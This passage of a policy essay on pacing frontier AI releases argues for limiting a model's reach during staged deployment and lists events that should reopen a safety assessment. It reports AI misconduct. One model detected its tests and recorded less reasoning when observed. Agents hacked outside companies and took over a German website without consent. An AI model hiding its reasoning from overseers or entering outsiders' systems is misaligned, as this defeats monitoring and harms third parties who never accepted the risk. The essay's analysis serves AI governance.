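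The mathematician Olle Häggström earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50, and he wants the car to stop. Even over six generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks.

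The forecast measures how far a delay holds back capabilities, which was only part of Anthropic's purpose. A hundred engineers can repair a lot in six weeks, and a monitor that works in January is useful even if dangerous models arrive almost on schedule. So the delay may well make Anthropic's next model safer to train, but it gives governments and other companies almost no extra time to prepare. The hold on releases keeps the public from misusing a new model, though Anthropic's own staff may still have access to it.

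#### Why companies seldom stop alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would learn that it was wrong. The Hugging Face timeline makes this a practical worry, because OpenAI had some of the evidence for weeks before it stopped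 anything. A company's promise to stop is much stronger if it specifies what observation would make it do so.

### Who bears the risk of learning from deployment

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that developers have to learn part of what they need to know by deploying models carefully, because test conditions never quite match real use and no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do. The July case supports this. Staff gave the model long, open-ended jobs that the existing tests did not include, and it behaved in ways those tests had not revealed.

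But OpenAI also learned from deployment that its tests were too short. It now tests models on longer tasks, and it could have done some of that before giving staff access. A developer that says only deployment could reveal a problem should have to defend that claim each time. The claim is most convincing when the developer has already tested the model on tasks as long, and with tools as powerful, as the ones its users will have.

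The stronger objection is that the developer gets the lessons and the revenue, while people who never accepted the risk may have to clean up a compromised server. OpenAI's employees know they are using an experimental model, and customers can agree to try an early version. But Hugging Face never agreed to anything, and neither did the three companies that Claude models hacked during cybersecurity tests. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over a German website without its owner's agreement and turned it into a message board.

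Limiting the number of users does little to protect outsiders. Fifty employees using an agent with internet access expose more outsiders to harm than 50,000 people using a chatbot without it. A staged release therefore has to limit what the model can reach as well as who can use it. The developer should also tell third parties promptly when its model has accessed their systems, and pay for any damage.

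Developers sometimes release a model even though testing has not shown whether it is safe. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Monitoring after launch may reveal misbehaviour that the tests missed, but it partly depends on the same written reasoning.

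On balance, the case for learning from deployment is good for limited internal use with working monitors, a tested off switch and little access to the outside world. It weakens as the model's reach grows, and it fails for irreversible harms.

### What should reopen an assessment

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework requires the company to record why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. OpenAI expects to learn of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Before launch, a developer can turn the recorded conditions into a list of triggers and name a person responsible for each. If a trigger occurs, access should stay at its current stage or go back one until that person has resolved the issue.

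These events should reopen an assessment:

- Further training, better prompts or a new tool raises the model's score on a test for a severe hazard, especially near a capability threshold.
- The developer gives the model more reach, such as internet access, memory, longer running times or the ability to work with other agents.
- Access is about to widen to people whom the developer has not vetted, or the developer plans to publish the weights.
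- Staff or monitors see a kind of misbehaviour that no existing test covers, even if it did no harm.
- An assumption in the safety case turns out to be false, as OpenAI's did in September.
- Someone finds a universal jailbreak, or the developer changes or removes a safeguard that the earlier results relied on.
- The monitor stops working, or staff discover activity that it never covered.
- A slow study finishes and contradicts the quick screen.
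- An outsider reports that the model has harmed them or entered their systems.
- Another developer discloses a serious incident with a model of similar ability and similar permissions.
- Six months pass without any of these events, or less if the developer has released a stronger model in the meantime.
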